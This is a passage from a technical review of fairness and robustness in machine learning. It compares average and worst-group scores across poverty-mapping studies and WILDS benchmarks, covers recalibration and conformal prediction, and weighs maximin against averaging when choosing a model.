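The second row shows that pulling predictions towards the mean does no harm if it shrinks every difference equally, because the places stay in the same order. Rural areas lose aid only if the gap between urban and rural areas shrinks more than the differences within each group, or if noise widens the spread. Rural areas gain aid and the urban poor lose it if a model captures the gap but few of the differences within groups, as in the last row.

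Aiken and colleagues made a similar comparison with real data by adding random noise to surveyed wealth until its squared error matched that of the satellite predictions. In most countries, the noisy figures overrated rural places more than the satellite predictions did. In the Philippines and the United States, the satellite predictions underrated rural places while the noisy figures overrated them. Random error therefore can't explain why the satellite predictions missed poor people in cities in those two countries.

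Within each country, the evidence for the two causes is weaker. Aiken and colleagues checked whether, across the 100 splits, rural areas lost more aid when the predictions had shrunk more. The correlation had the expected sign in every country, but its magnitude exceeded 0.13 only in Kenya, where it was −0.31. For reliance on urbanization, the correlation was 0.47 in the United States and 0.19 in the Philippines, but close to zero or slightly negative in several other countries.

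### Why recalibration needs reliable labels

If an agency knows which places are urban and which are rural, it can correct the balance between them. Aiken and colleagues tried two methods, both of which take their settings from the training places:

- Mean recalibration adds one number to all urban predictions and another to all rural ones, so that each group's mean prediction matches its mean surveyed wealth.
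- Threshold recalibration sets a separate cut-off for each group, so that the programme selects the same share of urban and of rural places as the survey data would.

Mean recalibration often brought the allocation closer to the survey-based one. It widens the gap between the groups without changing the spread within them, so it always moves aid towards rural areas. This could make the error worse in the Philippines and the United States, where aid needed to move the other way, and in Mexico it gave rural areas too much aid. Threshold recalibration left no significant difference from the survey-based allocation in any of the ten countries. This is expected when the training and test places are random samples of the same country, but an agency working in a country without surveys would not know what shares to aim for.

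Neither method changes the order of places within a group. Recalibration can change how many villages receive aid, but it can't replace a richer village with a poorer one in the same group that the model ranks as wealthier.

When the urban or rural labels for the test places were predicted from the satellite features instead of taken from the surveys, mean recalibration brought no significant improvement in most countries, and threshold recalibration did not reduce the misallocation. Aiken and colleagues suggest that predicted urbanization adds little information beyond what the wealth prediction already uses. For example, if a poor urban neighbourhood looks like a village, the model may get both its wealth and its label wrong, and the correction will then treat it as a village.

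Recalibration therefore needs an independent label for every place on the map, but surveys supply labels only for the places they visit. Aiken and colleagues note that increasingly detailed global estimates of urban and rural areas exist, and leave it to later work to determine whether these are good enough.

One candidate is the 2026 settlement map of Africa by Kakooei and colleagues. Among the ten countries, it could help only in Kenya and Nigeria. Covering every place there would not be enough, because each DHS survey uses its own country's definition of an urban area, and a map with a single definition for the continent would disagree with some surveys. An agency could avoid this problem by also labeling the surveyed places from the map and learning the corrections from those labels. But the DHS displaces the coordinates of surveyed places, so some villages would get the label of a nearby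 town. A map made from satellite images could also be wrong about the same places as the wealth model. Repeating the simulation for Kenya and Nigeria with the map's labels would show whether the labels bring the rural share closer to the survey's figure.

### Sri Lanka and East Africa

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* used satellite data and mobile phone records to rank Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative units by wealth, with a wealth index from the 2012 census as ground truth. The rank correlation was 0.756 among rural units and 0.516 among urban ones. Performance was also worse for the urban group in Kenya and Nigeria.

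The study warns against drawing strong conclusions from this difference. The model learned to predict whether a unit's index fell below a fixed cut-off, and all 1,925 units below it were rural, so its training data included no urban units labelled as poor. The index may also vary less among urban units, which alone would lower the correlation. The lack of urban units below the cut-off doesn't mean that Sri Lanka has no urban poverty, and the study recommends a measure that captures deprivation within cities.

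Performance also differed between provinces. When the study selected the poorest quarter of units with whole administrative divisions held out, the overall hit rate was 83%. When it held out a whole province and ranked the units there, the hit rate was 94% in Western Province but 46% in Northern Province. A lottery would achieve 25%. An urban-rural score alone would not have revealed the weakness in the north. Infrastructure, phone coverage and the civil war's legacy are possible reasons for it, but the study did not test them.

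Errors in the reference measure add to the model's errors. The study compared the census index with an official estimate of consumption poverty for 331 larger districts, and only 17 districts were among the 25 poorest on both. A model that reproduced the index perfectly would still miss 8 of the 25 districts with the most consumption poverty. The study also could not rule out that the image-processing network had been trained on data from the test areas, so the model's scores may be somewhat too high.

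In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026) examined the direction of the errors in East Africa. Their models overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single economic sector. They tended to underestimate it in wealthier, urbanized places with more varied economies. Predictions pulled towards the mean would show this pattern, and it would make poor places look less in need of aid.

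Ru and colleagues also tested spatial methods, which allow relationships to vary from place to place. These methods improved overall accuracy but helped only marginally in the areas where models usually do badly. On PovertyMap, by contrast, Crasto and Rolf's location-based model raised the worst-group correlation considerably. The findings are compatible because a model can get better at ranking villages while still overestimating the welfare of nearly all of them. Ru and colleagues conclude that maps of poor and rural regions need more representative survey data and better satellite indicators of poverty.

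### Predictions with error margins

A wealth map usually shows a single value for each place. *Beyond Point Predictions* adds an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The study used surveys of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries and a wealth index from 0 to 100. Its model explained 75% of the variation in wealth, one of the best results for such maps, but the median interval was 28.7 points wide. Around the average wealth score, an interval that wide runs from 18.1, where households have basic floors and few durable goods, to 46.8, where households have televisions and refrigerators.

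A short calculation shows why a high r-squared leaves such wide intervals. If the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, and $s_y$ is the standard deviation of true wealth, a 90% interval has the width

$$2 \times 1.645 \times s_y\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

With an R-squared of 0.75, the square root of 1 − R² is 0.5, so the satellite images only halve the width of the interval that every place would get without them. The reduction is much smaller within a group. With an R-squared of 0.32, the lower of Yeh and colleagues' two within-group values, the interval would be only about 18% narrower than one based on the group's mean and spread alone.

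The intervals in the study do not assume normal errors. They come from conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's intervals using places that the model has not seen:

1. Train the model to predict the 5th and the 95th percentile of wealth for each place.
2. For each surveyed place in a separate calibration set, measure how far the true value lies outside this range. Count the distance as negative if the value lies inside.
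3. Find the distance that about 90% of these places do not exceed.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outward by that distance, or inward if it is negative.

The resulting intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time, as long as the new places resemble the calibration places. The 90% is an average over all places, so it can hide a weak group just as average accuracy can. If 60% of places are rural, the intervals could contain the true value for 96% of rural places but only 81% of urban ones and still reach 90% overall.

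Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, give a guarantee for the worst group instead. With $\hat C(X)$ for the set of values predicted for a place and *K* groups, they require

$$\min_{k=1,\dots,K} P_k\big(Y \in \hat C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $P_k$ is the probability for places from group *k*, and α is 10% for a 90% guarantee. Like a worst-group accuracy, this guarantee extends to any mix of the listed groups but not to a new country.

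The basic method calibrates an interval for each group and takes their union. If an image would give an interval of 15 to 35 for a rural place and 25 to 60 for an urban one, the union runs from 15 to 60, which protects both groups without anyone needing to know which one the place belongs to. An agency with a reliable label could use the shorter interval for that group. The union can be needlessly wide, so Yang and Jin also train a scoring rule shared by all groups to make it smaller. In experiments on satellite images and medical data, they report coverage close to the required level in the worst group and much smaller sets than with the basic method.

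### Deciding when to survey

Many programmes need to know only whether a place falls below a poverty line. *Beyond Point Predictions* sets the line at 20 on its index and lets the model leave a place undecided if its interval crosses the line. A method called conformalized thresholding calibrates the two possible errors separately, so that each stays at or below a chosen rate, here 5%.

| Rule | Poor places classified as above the line | Other places classified as below it | Places classified |
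|---|---|---|---|
| Single predicted value | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Model's own intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Standard conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Using the single predicted value, the model had an overall error rate of 15.7%, but it wrongly classified a fifth of the poor places as not poor. Conformalized thresholding reduced that share to 5% and still classified more than two thirds of all places.

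The study extends this method to a full aid programme called SAFE. The programme first drops places confidently predicted to be above the eligibility line, while capping the share of eligible places it wrongly drops. It then sends aid directly to places confidently predicted to be below the line and surveys the rest. An automatic search sets how readily the programme surveys, using estimates of how much aid each setting would deliver per eligible recipient. In simulations for 17 countries, using models trained only on other countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient than giving to everyone or surveying everyone.

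The size of this advantage depends on the assumed costs. The simulated budget equals the estimated cost of surveying every neighbourhood once, so a complete survey would leave no money for aid. Surveying would compare better in a programme whose transfers were large relative to the cost of a survey.

The cap on wrongly dropped places is also an average across all eligible places. SAFE tends to give aid directly in poorer rural areas and to withhold it from dense urban centres. If a tenth of the eligible places were urban, SAFE could drop half of those urban places and still keep the overall rate at 5%. The study suggests calibrating separately for groups that matter to policy, but leaves this to future work.

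Calibrating each group separately under a 5% cap would require at least 19 eligible places per group in the calibration data, because with fewer the method can't set a cut-off that meets the guarantee. The Philippine survey that Aiken and colleagues used has 1,213 places, of which about 24 would be urban places in the poorest fifth. The survey from Honduras has 1,128 places, of which only about one would be. A programme in Honduras therefore could not safely exclude any urban place based on the map, and would have to survey them all or give them all aid.

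## Average and worst-group scores on other benchmarks

PovertyMap scores models by correlation, but most other benchmarks use accuracy, which makes the difference between average and worst-group scores easier to interpret. With standard training (ERM), the difference ranges from under 3 percentage points to more than 36.

| Dataset | Groups | Average | Worst group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
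| CivilComments | Identity mentioned, toxic or not | 92.2% | 56.0% | 36.2 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type and background | 97.0% | 63.7% | 33.3 |
| FMoW, 2021 image model | World region | 53.0% | 32.3% | 20.7 |
| FMoW, newer image model | World region | 67.1% | 47.6% | 19.5 |
| Amazon | Reviewer | 71.9% | 53.8% (10th percentile) | 18.1 |
| iNat-Biomes | Biome | 58.8% | 53.1% | 5.7 |
| YFCC | Urban or rural | 50.7% | 48.1% | 2.6 |

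Sagawa and colleagues reported the Waterbirds figures. Koh and colleagues reported those for CivilComments, Amazon and the older FMoW model, and Crasto and Rolf reported the rest. The gaps between average and worst-group scores have different causes, and some are much easier to close than others.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Waterbirds was designed to have a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy, and its rare combinations of bird and background are hard only because the backgrounds are misleading. The bird is visible in every image and the label is correct, so a model that stops relying on the background can do well in all four groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, only 2.1 points below its average. Later methods such as *Just Train Twice* have tried to do well in every group with fewer group labels.

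CivilComments also contains a shortcut, but training has closed less of the gap between average and worst-group scores. In the test data, about 32% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians, and the training data have similar proportions. A model can therefore lower its training loss by treating mentions of some identities as evidence of toxicity.

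The standard model recognized only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention "other religions", a category that includes Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism. The test set contains 520 such comments out of 133,782. Classifying all 520 correctly would have raised average accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Group DRO raised the worst-group score from 56.0% to 70.0% and lowered the average from 92.2% to 89.9%. Most of this gain did not require information about identities. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and when Koh and colleagues drew toxic and harmless comments equally often in training, the worst-group score reached 69.2%. The version of Group DRO that scored 70.0% also distinguished comments that mention Black people from the rest, but the 0.8-point difference is well within the variation between training runs. A version with 512 groups, one for every combination of the label and the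 eight identities, did about as well.

The differences between identities are easier to see once the two classes have equal influence. The accuracies below come from Group DRO with just two groups, toxic and harmless comments:

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
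| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The model wrongly flagged about 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. It also caught a larger share of the toxic comments that mention Black people than of those that mention Christians. Both results would follow if the model gave a higher toxicity score to any comment that mentions Black people and applied the same cut-off to all comments. A higher cut-off for comments that mention Black people would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the toxic ones.

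The lowest of the sixteen accuracies is 69.2%, for toxic comments that mention Christians. A reader who saw only this worst-group score would learn that the model misses toxic comments, but could overlook how often it flags harmless comments about Black people.

Some of the gap may be impossible to remove, because annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities, which would make those labels less reliable. Koh and colleagues could not measure this by training a model only on comments that mention one identity, because there were too few to train an accurate model. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

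The CivilComments groups depend on whom a comment mentions, not on who wrote it, but performance can differ by author too. Koh and colleagues cite research from before 2021 that found commercial speech recognition systems made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, and more for speakers of some dialects. Language software also did worse on African-American Vernacular English than on Standard American English, even at basic tasks such as identifying a text's language. A toxicity model could score well on all sixteen CivilComments groups and still misclassify comments written in a dialect. Checking this would require test data grouped by dialect or author. Many languages other than English have less training and test data, so poor performance is more likely and harder to measure.

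### Africa in the land-use data

In FMoW, the gap appears only when the test images are newer than the training images. Koh and colleagues report these accuracies for the standard model, which they trained on images from 2002 to 2013. The image counts come from Crasto and Rolf.

| Region | Training images | Accuracy on other images from 2002–2013 | Accuracy on images from 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
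| Europe | 34,816 | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Americas | 20,973 | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 17,809 | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Oceania | 1,641 | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| Africa | 1,582 | 69.1% | 32.3% |

On the later images, accuracy was 55.7% for all regions outside Africa combined. Africa supplies 12% of those images and lowers the overall average to 53.0%. That average is less than 3 points below the accuracy for the other regions, but more than 20 points above the accuracy for Africa.

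A shortage of training images can't be the whole explanation. Oceania has almost as few, yet it had the highest accuracy of any region on the later images. Koh and colleagues suggest that Oceania's infrastructure looks more like that of the regions with plenty of data, so a model can apply what it learned from those regions.

The dataset's African images also show far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes than those from other continents. This could make them harder for a model trained mostly on other continents, but it can't explain the drop by itself, because the model did well on African images from before 2013. Something else must also have changed, such as the mix of building and land uses within Africa. Koh and colleagues found no similarly large change in that mix across the whole dataset after 2013. They also looked for an effect from a new satellite sensor introduced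 in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than abruptly.

The paper's best evidence that time matters is that accuracy in the lowest-scoring region rose to 48.6% when half of the training images came from 2013 to 2018. But the number of African training images probably rose too. Africa's share was 2% of the original training images, 4% of the validation images from 2013 to 2016, and 12% of the test images from 2016 on. If its share of the newer training images was between 4% and 12%, the model was trained on between 2,300 and 5,300 African images instead of 1,582. The improvement could have come from newer images, more African images, or both.

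Crasto and Rolf used the same training and test images as Koh and colleagues did in 2021, but their standard model scored 67.1% on average and 47.6% in the worst region, compared with 53.0% and 32.3%. The main difference is the image model. Koh and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Crasto and Rolf fine-tuned a large version of CLIP with 428 million parameters. They also used other training settings, such as 5 passes through the data instead of up to 50. The average rose by 14.1 points and the worst-region score by 15.3, so the gap between them barely changed, from 20.7 points to 19.5.

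The two studies also differ on how methods that use groups in training compare with ERM. In the 2021 study, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, with years as the groups, all had slightly lower worst-region scores than ERM. Crasto and Rolf used continents as the groups, and their Group DRO model scored 50.0% in the worst region, 2.4 points above ERM, and 65.0% on average, 2.1 points below it. Training with regional groups may have helped the worst-region score, but the standard errors of the two worst-region scores are about 1 point each, so the gain could be partly chance.

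The paper's best model scored 66.6% on average and 55.8% in the worst region. It has a separate prediction layer for each region and uses a place's coordinates to decide how much weight each layer gets. It scored 8.2 points higher than ERM in the worst region and 0.5 points lower on average. Three close variants scored between 53.1% and 54.2% in the worst region, so most of the gain is unlikely to come from picking the version that scored highest by chance. On 14 November 2025, the best worst-region score on the public leaderboard was 51.8%.

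### Differences between reviewers

The Amazon test set covers reviewers who don't appear in the training data. The standard model's accuracy ranged from 12% for one reviewer to 100% for others, with an average of 71.9% and a 10th percentile of 53.8%.

Part of this spread is chance, because each reviewer has only 75 test reviews. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model had the same true accuracy of 71.9% for everyone, the 10th percentile would still be only 65.4%. This might suggest that chance accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points in the gap. However, independent sources of variation add up as variances, not as distances from the average. If reviewers' accuracies are roughly normally distributed, their observed standard deviation is about 14 points, and chance contributes about 5. Removing it leaves

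$$\sqrt{14^2 - 5^2} \approx 13 \text{ points}$$

and the 10th percentile of the reviewers' true accuracies would then be about 55%. Almost all of the gap is real.

By the same calculation, chance explains more of the gap between average and 10th-percentile accuracy for Yelp reviews, which Koh and colleagues considered for WILDS but left out, than for Amazon reviews. The Yelp average was 71.5% and the 10th percentile 56.0%, a gap of 15.5 points compared with Amazon's 18.1. Each Yelp reviewer has only 25 test reviews, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points across reviewers, and the observed standard deviation is 12. Without this noise, Yelp's 10th percentile would be about 61%, and the gaps would be roughly 10 points for Yelp and 17 for Amazon.

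For Amazon reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data, the model's average accuracy was 74.7% and its 10th-percentile accuracy was 57.3%. Both are about 3 points higher than for new reviewers, and the gap between them is almost the same, so being new to the model isn't the main reason accuracy is low for some reviewers. On FMoW, by contrast, there was hardly any gap until the images were newer than the training data.

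No training method in the comparison raised the 10th percentile. Group DRO scored 53.3%, and giving each star rating equal weight lowered the score to 52.0%. This is probably because people use stars differently. One reviewer gave five stars to a pair of shoes while complaining that the colour faded very quickly and was less black than in the picture. The text alone doesn't show that this reviewer rates generously, but a model could adjust for that if it also had a few of the reviewer's earlier ratings. Koh and colleagues suggest adapting predictions to each user.

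### A higher average and a lower worst group

iNat-Biomes contains photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife sightings. The task is to choose among 8,142 species, and the groups are 14 biomes, such as tundra, desert and mangrove. Crasto and Rolf found that adding location helped most models a great deal, since few species live everywhere. But one model improved on average while doing worse in the worst biome:

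| Model | Average | Worst biome |
|---|---|---|
| Image only (ERM) | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| A prediction layer per biome, weighted by sines and cosines of the coordinates | 65.2% | 47.0% |
| A prediction layer per biome, weighted by GeoCLIP | 60.7% | 55.1% |
| Image features and GeoCLIP features side by side | 73.6% | 71.1% |

The second model scored 6.4 points higher on average but 6.1 points lower in the worst biome, so the gap between the average and worst-biome scores grew from 5.7 to 18.2 points. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in the worst biome.

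The design that worked best on FMoW failed on iNat-Biomes. Crasto and Rolf do not establish why different designs suit different datasets, but the amount of data per group may be one reason. In FMoW, the region with the fewest images has 1,582 for 62 categories, or about 26 per category. In iNat-Biomes, tundra has 762 training photographs for 8,142 species, fewer than one for every ten species. A prediction layer that learns mainly from so few photographs will be poor, and predictions for places in that biome may rely heavily on it. Placing the location features next to the image features avoids this problem because all biomes then share one prediction layer.

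The fall in the worst biome's score is less certain than the rise in the average. Five of the biomes have 69 to 151 test photographs each, and together they make up less than 3% of the test set. If the worst biome were the smallest one, a loss of 6.1 points would amount to about four photographs. The published standard errors, 0.5 points for ERM and 1.4 for the second model, measure the variation between training runs scored on the same test photographs, so they leave out the uncertainty from having so few photographs. The validation and test sets are also identical, so all the scores in the table are probably a little too high.

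### Where the scores stay close

YFCC consists of photographs taken in the United States and posted on Flickr, in 100 categories. Half of the training photographs come from urban places and half from rural ones, and the test set is split almost equally. An average accuracy of 50.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 48.1% imply about 53% for the other group. All the methods that Crasto and Rolf tried scored between 46.2% and 49.2% in the worse group, and none scored more than 3.6 points below its own average there. The gaps may be small because neither group is rare and the mix hardly changes between training and testing. The categories may also look much the same in urban and rural places, although the study did not test this.

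Several datasets that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS showed little loss under a shift:

| Data | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | New York | California | 87.9% in New York, 86.9% in California |
| Street scenes | Day and night | Outside daytime only | 87.1% on the mix, 89.7% outside daytime |
| Amazon reviews | 2000–2013 | 2014–2018 | 76.0% average, 75.4% in the worst year |
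| Yelp reviews | 2006–2013 | 2014–2019 | 76.0% average, 73.9% in the worst year |

The street-scene result depends on the task. The model only had to identify which kinds of object were in the picture, and at night a pair of tail lights is enough to recognize a car. When other researchers tested models on locating or outlining objects, the models did worse at night.

The gap between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy can also be small and change direction on new data. Py150, a WILDS dataset for completing Python code, measures accuracy on class and method names, which make up about 12% of the test data. These names are harder for programmers to type from memory than brackets or keywords, and they vary from project to project, while brackets and keywords are the same in any Python program. In familiar code collections, a standard model was 75.4% accurate on names and 74.5% accurate overall.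 In new collections, it was 67.9% accurate on names and 69.6% accurate overall.

One omitted dataset had wide performance gaps between groups that distribution shift could not explain. It covers New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy, under which police stopped pedestrians on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the task was to predict which of them had one. Koh and colleagues, who state that they oppose the policy, set the model's cut-off so that it found 60% of the weapons. They then measured precision, the share of flagged pedestrians who had a weapon. Precision was 36% for white, 18% for Hispanic and 14% for Black pedestrians.

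Most of the data came from the low-scoring groups, since Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of those stopped. When Koh and colleagues trained a model only on stops of Black pedestrians, its precision for them was no better, at 13%. Precision depends heavily on what share of the people stopped in a group have a weapon. Police had stopped Black people on much weaker grounds, and those they stopped were only a fifth as likely as stopped white people to have a weapon. Group DRO would probably not have helped, because giving a group more weight in training does not change the share of its members who had weapons.

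Koh and colleagues selected datasets for WILDS where a shift lowered performance and left out many where it did not, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how common large gaps are. Its gaps are examples of what can happen on realistic data, and a new dataset may not have a gap of similar size.

### Pretrained models for tables

Large-scale pretraining has not removed the problem for tabular data. Kim and colleagues compared models on five public datasets, with tasks such as predicting a person's income bracket, a credit card default, or an online purchase. For each yes-or-no attribute they examined, they formed four groups by combining its values with those of the label. They then averaged the results over the attributes and datasets.

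| Model | Mean of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with standard training | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN-3, pretrained | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN-3 with ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9% | 48.0% |
| GEORGE, Group DRO on estimated groups | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| TabPFN-3 adapted with Group DRO on estimated groups | 79.3% | 72.6% |

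TabPFN-3 is only about 2 points better than XGBoost in the worst group, and ordinary fine-tuning adds almost nothing. The adapted version gains nearly 25 points while changing only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model.

TabPFN predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled training examples and giving more weight to those it treats as relevant. In the simulation with four known groups, Kim and colleagues measured how much of this weight fell on examples from the new case's own group. The median was 97% for cases from the large groups but only 23% for cases from the small ones, so the model predicted most small-group cases largely from the labels of other groups. After the adaptation, the medians were 64% for the large groups and 56% for the small ones.

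The mean in the table counts every group equally, so if some groups are rare, the adapted TabPFN could still have a lower average over all examples than the original.

The adaptation also lowered the worst-group score in some cases. On US census data, where the task was again to predict income, it raised the score from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona and from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan, but lowered it from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts. The score also fell, from 71.9% to 66.4%, when Kim and colleagues trained the model on Massachusetts data and tested it in Michigan. The two settings where the score fell had the highest worst-group scores of the six census settings before adaptation. Protecting estimated groups seems to help most when the original model does very badly on some group, and it can reduce accuracy when the model already does fairly well on every group.

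### Whether the average predicts the worst group

Average and worst-group scores can be far apart and still rank models the same way. If every model's worst-group score were exactly 20 points below its average, the model with the highest average would also have the highest worst-group score. Crasto and Rolf's results allow a rough test of whether the two scores rank models similarly on four datasets. The last column gives the correlation between the two scores across the models in their main comparison, calculated from the published figures.

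| Dataset | Models | Gap for ERM | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | 13 | 0.33 (in *r*) | 0.97 |
| YFCC | 15 | 2.6 points | 0.97 |
| iNat-Biomes | 15 | 5.7 points | 0.89 |
| FMoW | 17 | 19.5 points | 0.24 |

On PovertyMap, the overall correlation doesn't describe well how accurately a model ranks places within groups, but it is a good guide to which of these models ranks them better. The models' overall correlations differ only slightly, though. A rise of 0.01 in the overall correlation goes with a rise of about 0.03 in the worst-group score, so rounding or noise in the overall correlation could easily hide an improvement that matters.

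On FMoW, average scores barely predict worst-region scores. ERM has the highest average of the 17 models but the lowest worst-region score. The correlation is weak partly because the averages only range from 64.7% to 67.1%, and a narrow range lowers a correlation. The same effect appears on iNat-Biomes, where the correlation is 0.89 across all models but about 0.6 among the eight with averages above 70%. Those eight have worst-biome scores from 64.7% to 71.1%, so an average that separates good models from bad ones can still be of limited use for choosing among the good ones. The models in each comparison are variants of a few designs, so these correlations may not hold for other kinds of model.

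The correlation between average and worst-group accuracy seems to depend more on how the models were trained than on the size of the gap. Koh and colleagues report seven models on CivilComments. Across the six that gave toxic and harmless comments equal or adjusted weight, the correlation is 0.92. Adding the seventh, ERM, which has the highest average and by far the lowest worst-group accuracy, changes it to −0.66.

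The tabular results, which use an equal-weight mean instead of the average, have the same pattern. Across eleven standard and pretrained models, including fine-tuned TabPFN, the correlation between the mean and the worst-group score is 0.99. Adding the seven methods designed for robustness lowers the correlation to about 0.5. GEORGE has a slightly lower mean than XGBoost but a worst-group score almost 17 points higher.

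A plausible reason is that models trained in the same way trade off performance between groups similarly. A model that learns the task better tends to improve on every group, so both scores rise. A method like Group DRO changes the tradeoff and can raise the worst-group score while the average stays the same or falls.

Even repeated runs of one method can have similar average accuracy but different worst-group scores. When Koh and colleagues trained the standard CivilComments model five times with different random starting points, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for the worst-group score. Yang and colleagues found the same problem within a single run when they used overall accuracy to decide when to stop training.

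## When to judge a model by its worst group

On PovertyMap, the overall and worst-group scores rank models in much the same order. On FMoW and CivilComments they don't, so a developer has to decide which score should count. The argument for the worst-group score has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows the mix of groups the model will meet in use, or the mix will change.
2. The lowest group score is the highest average that anyone can guarantee over all mixes of the listed groups.
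3. Poor performance in a group harms the people in it, and good performance for other people does not make up for that harm.
4. Developers should therefore choose the model whose lowest group score is highest.

The two premises about the mix are statistical. One is that the mix is unknown, which is true for some uses and not for others. The other is the guarantee, a theorem proved earlier for accuracy and other scores that are means over examples. The premise about harm is ethical, so no test result can establish it. Two people could agree on every group's accuracy and still disagree about whether 100 fewer errors in cities outweigh 50 more in villages.

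The statistical premises alone do not lead to the conclusion. The two models discussed earlier have average accuracies of 96 − 36*q* and 92 − 8*q* percent when the minority's share is *q*. If an agency thinks *q* is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the expected share is 10%. Only this expected share matters for expected accuracy, because both averages are linear in *q*. Model 1 therefore has the higher expected accuracy, at 92.4% against 91.2%. The worst-group rule would still select model 2, which scores 84% in its worse group against model 1's 60%.

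The agency needs a reason for caution to justify preferring the guarantee. It may be unable to put probabilities on the possible mixes, or it may stand to lose more from a very bad result than it would gain from a good one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites the view that a rule favoring the guarantee is useful in high-stakes decisions where people are risk-averse.

The ethical premise requires fewer additional assumptions. If benefits to the majority can't make up for harm to the minority, it hardly matters whether the agency knows how large the minority is.

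### The maximin principle

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Machine-learning authors often take it from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing between arrangements without knowing what they would receive would rationally pick the one with the best worst outcome (Diaz, *Pessimistic Evaluation*, 2024). Choosing by the average follows utilitarianism, which counts only the total. According to *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024), the economist John Harsanyi criticized Rawls's theory as unsuitable as a basis for morality. Someone who had an equal chance of being any member of society and wanted the highest expected welfare would choose the highest average. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that Rawls's principles concern the basic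 structure of society, and that it is an open question whether they can justify a measure for a single model.

Worst-group scores are also only partly Rawlsian. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes this kind of target as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, because each group's score is an average.

Rawls was also concerned with welfare, not accuracy. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out that his principle requires developers to identify the worst-off and measure their absolute welfare. The group with the lowest accuracy may not be the worst-off. In seven of the ten countries that Aiken and colleagues studied, the maps ranked urban places less accurately than rural ones, although urban places were richer on average in all ten. Raising the lowest score in those seven countries would improve the map for the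 group that is better off on average.

### When the mix is known

If an agency knows the mix of groups and only the total number of errors matters, it should choose the model with the best average performance on that mix. Diaz gives the example of a commercial search service whose scores track its revenue. In the two-model example, if the minority's share is fixed at 10%, model 2 makes 1,200 more errors than model 1 in every 100,000 decisions.

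The total is often not all that matters, however, and the errors fall on different people:

| | Errors among 90,000 majority cases | Errors among 10,000 minority cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 7,600 |
| Model 2 | 7,200 | 1,600 | 8,800 |

Model 2 makes 2,400 fewer minority errors but 3,600 more majority errors, so it is the better choice if a minority error is more than 1.5 times as bad as a majority error. That might be true in a cash programme if the minority is much poorer. Choosing by the average means counting every error as equally bad, while choosing by the minimum means accepting any number of extra majority errors to avoid one minority error, as long as the minority remains the worse group. Most people probably hold a view between these two, and they can use the numbers in the table to choose a model.

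An agency may know only the maximum share the minority could have. If that maximum is above one seventh, the share at which the two models' averages are equal, model 2 has the better guarantee. If it is below one seventh, model 1 has the better average under every possible mix, and choosing by worst-group score would be a mistake unless the agency gives extra weight to minority errors.

### Groups that are harder for every model

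A model may score low on a group because the group's examples are harder, not because the model has failed it. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so even a model trained only on those regions might score low there.

The fair comparison is with a model trained on data from the test groups and scored on the same test data. Koh and colleagues lacked enough labelled data to train on the test groups alone, so for several datasets they mixed test groups into the training data, as in their PovertyMap experiment with all 23 countries. This raised accuracy on wheat from 49.6% to 63.3%, and PovertyMap's worst-group score from 0.45 to 0.60. A new method that reached 0.58 on PovertyMap would therefore close most of the gap due to the change of countries, although 0.58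 is still a low correlation. Scores above 0.60 may be possible, because a model trained only on the test countries may do better than one that also has to fit the others. Better images or a better network could also raise the score.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, express the distinction as a formula. They use the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what actually happened. For a model *h*, the expected error in group *g* is

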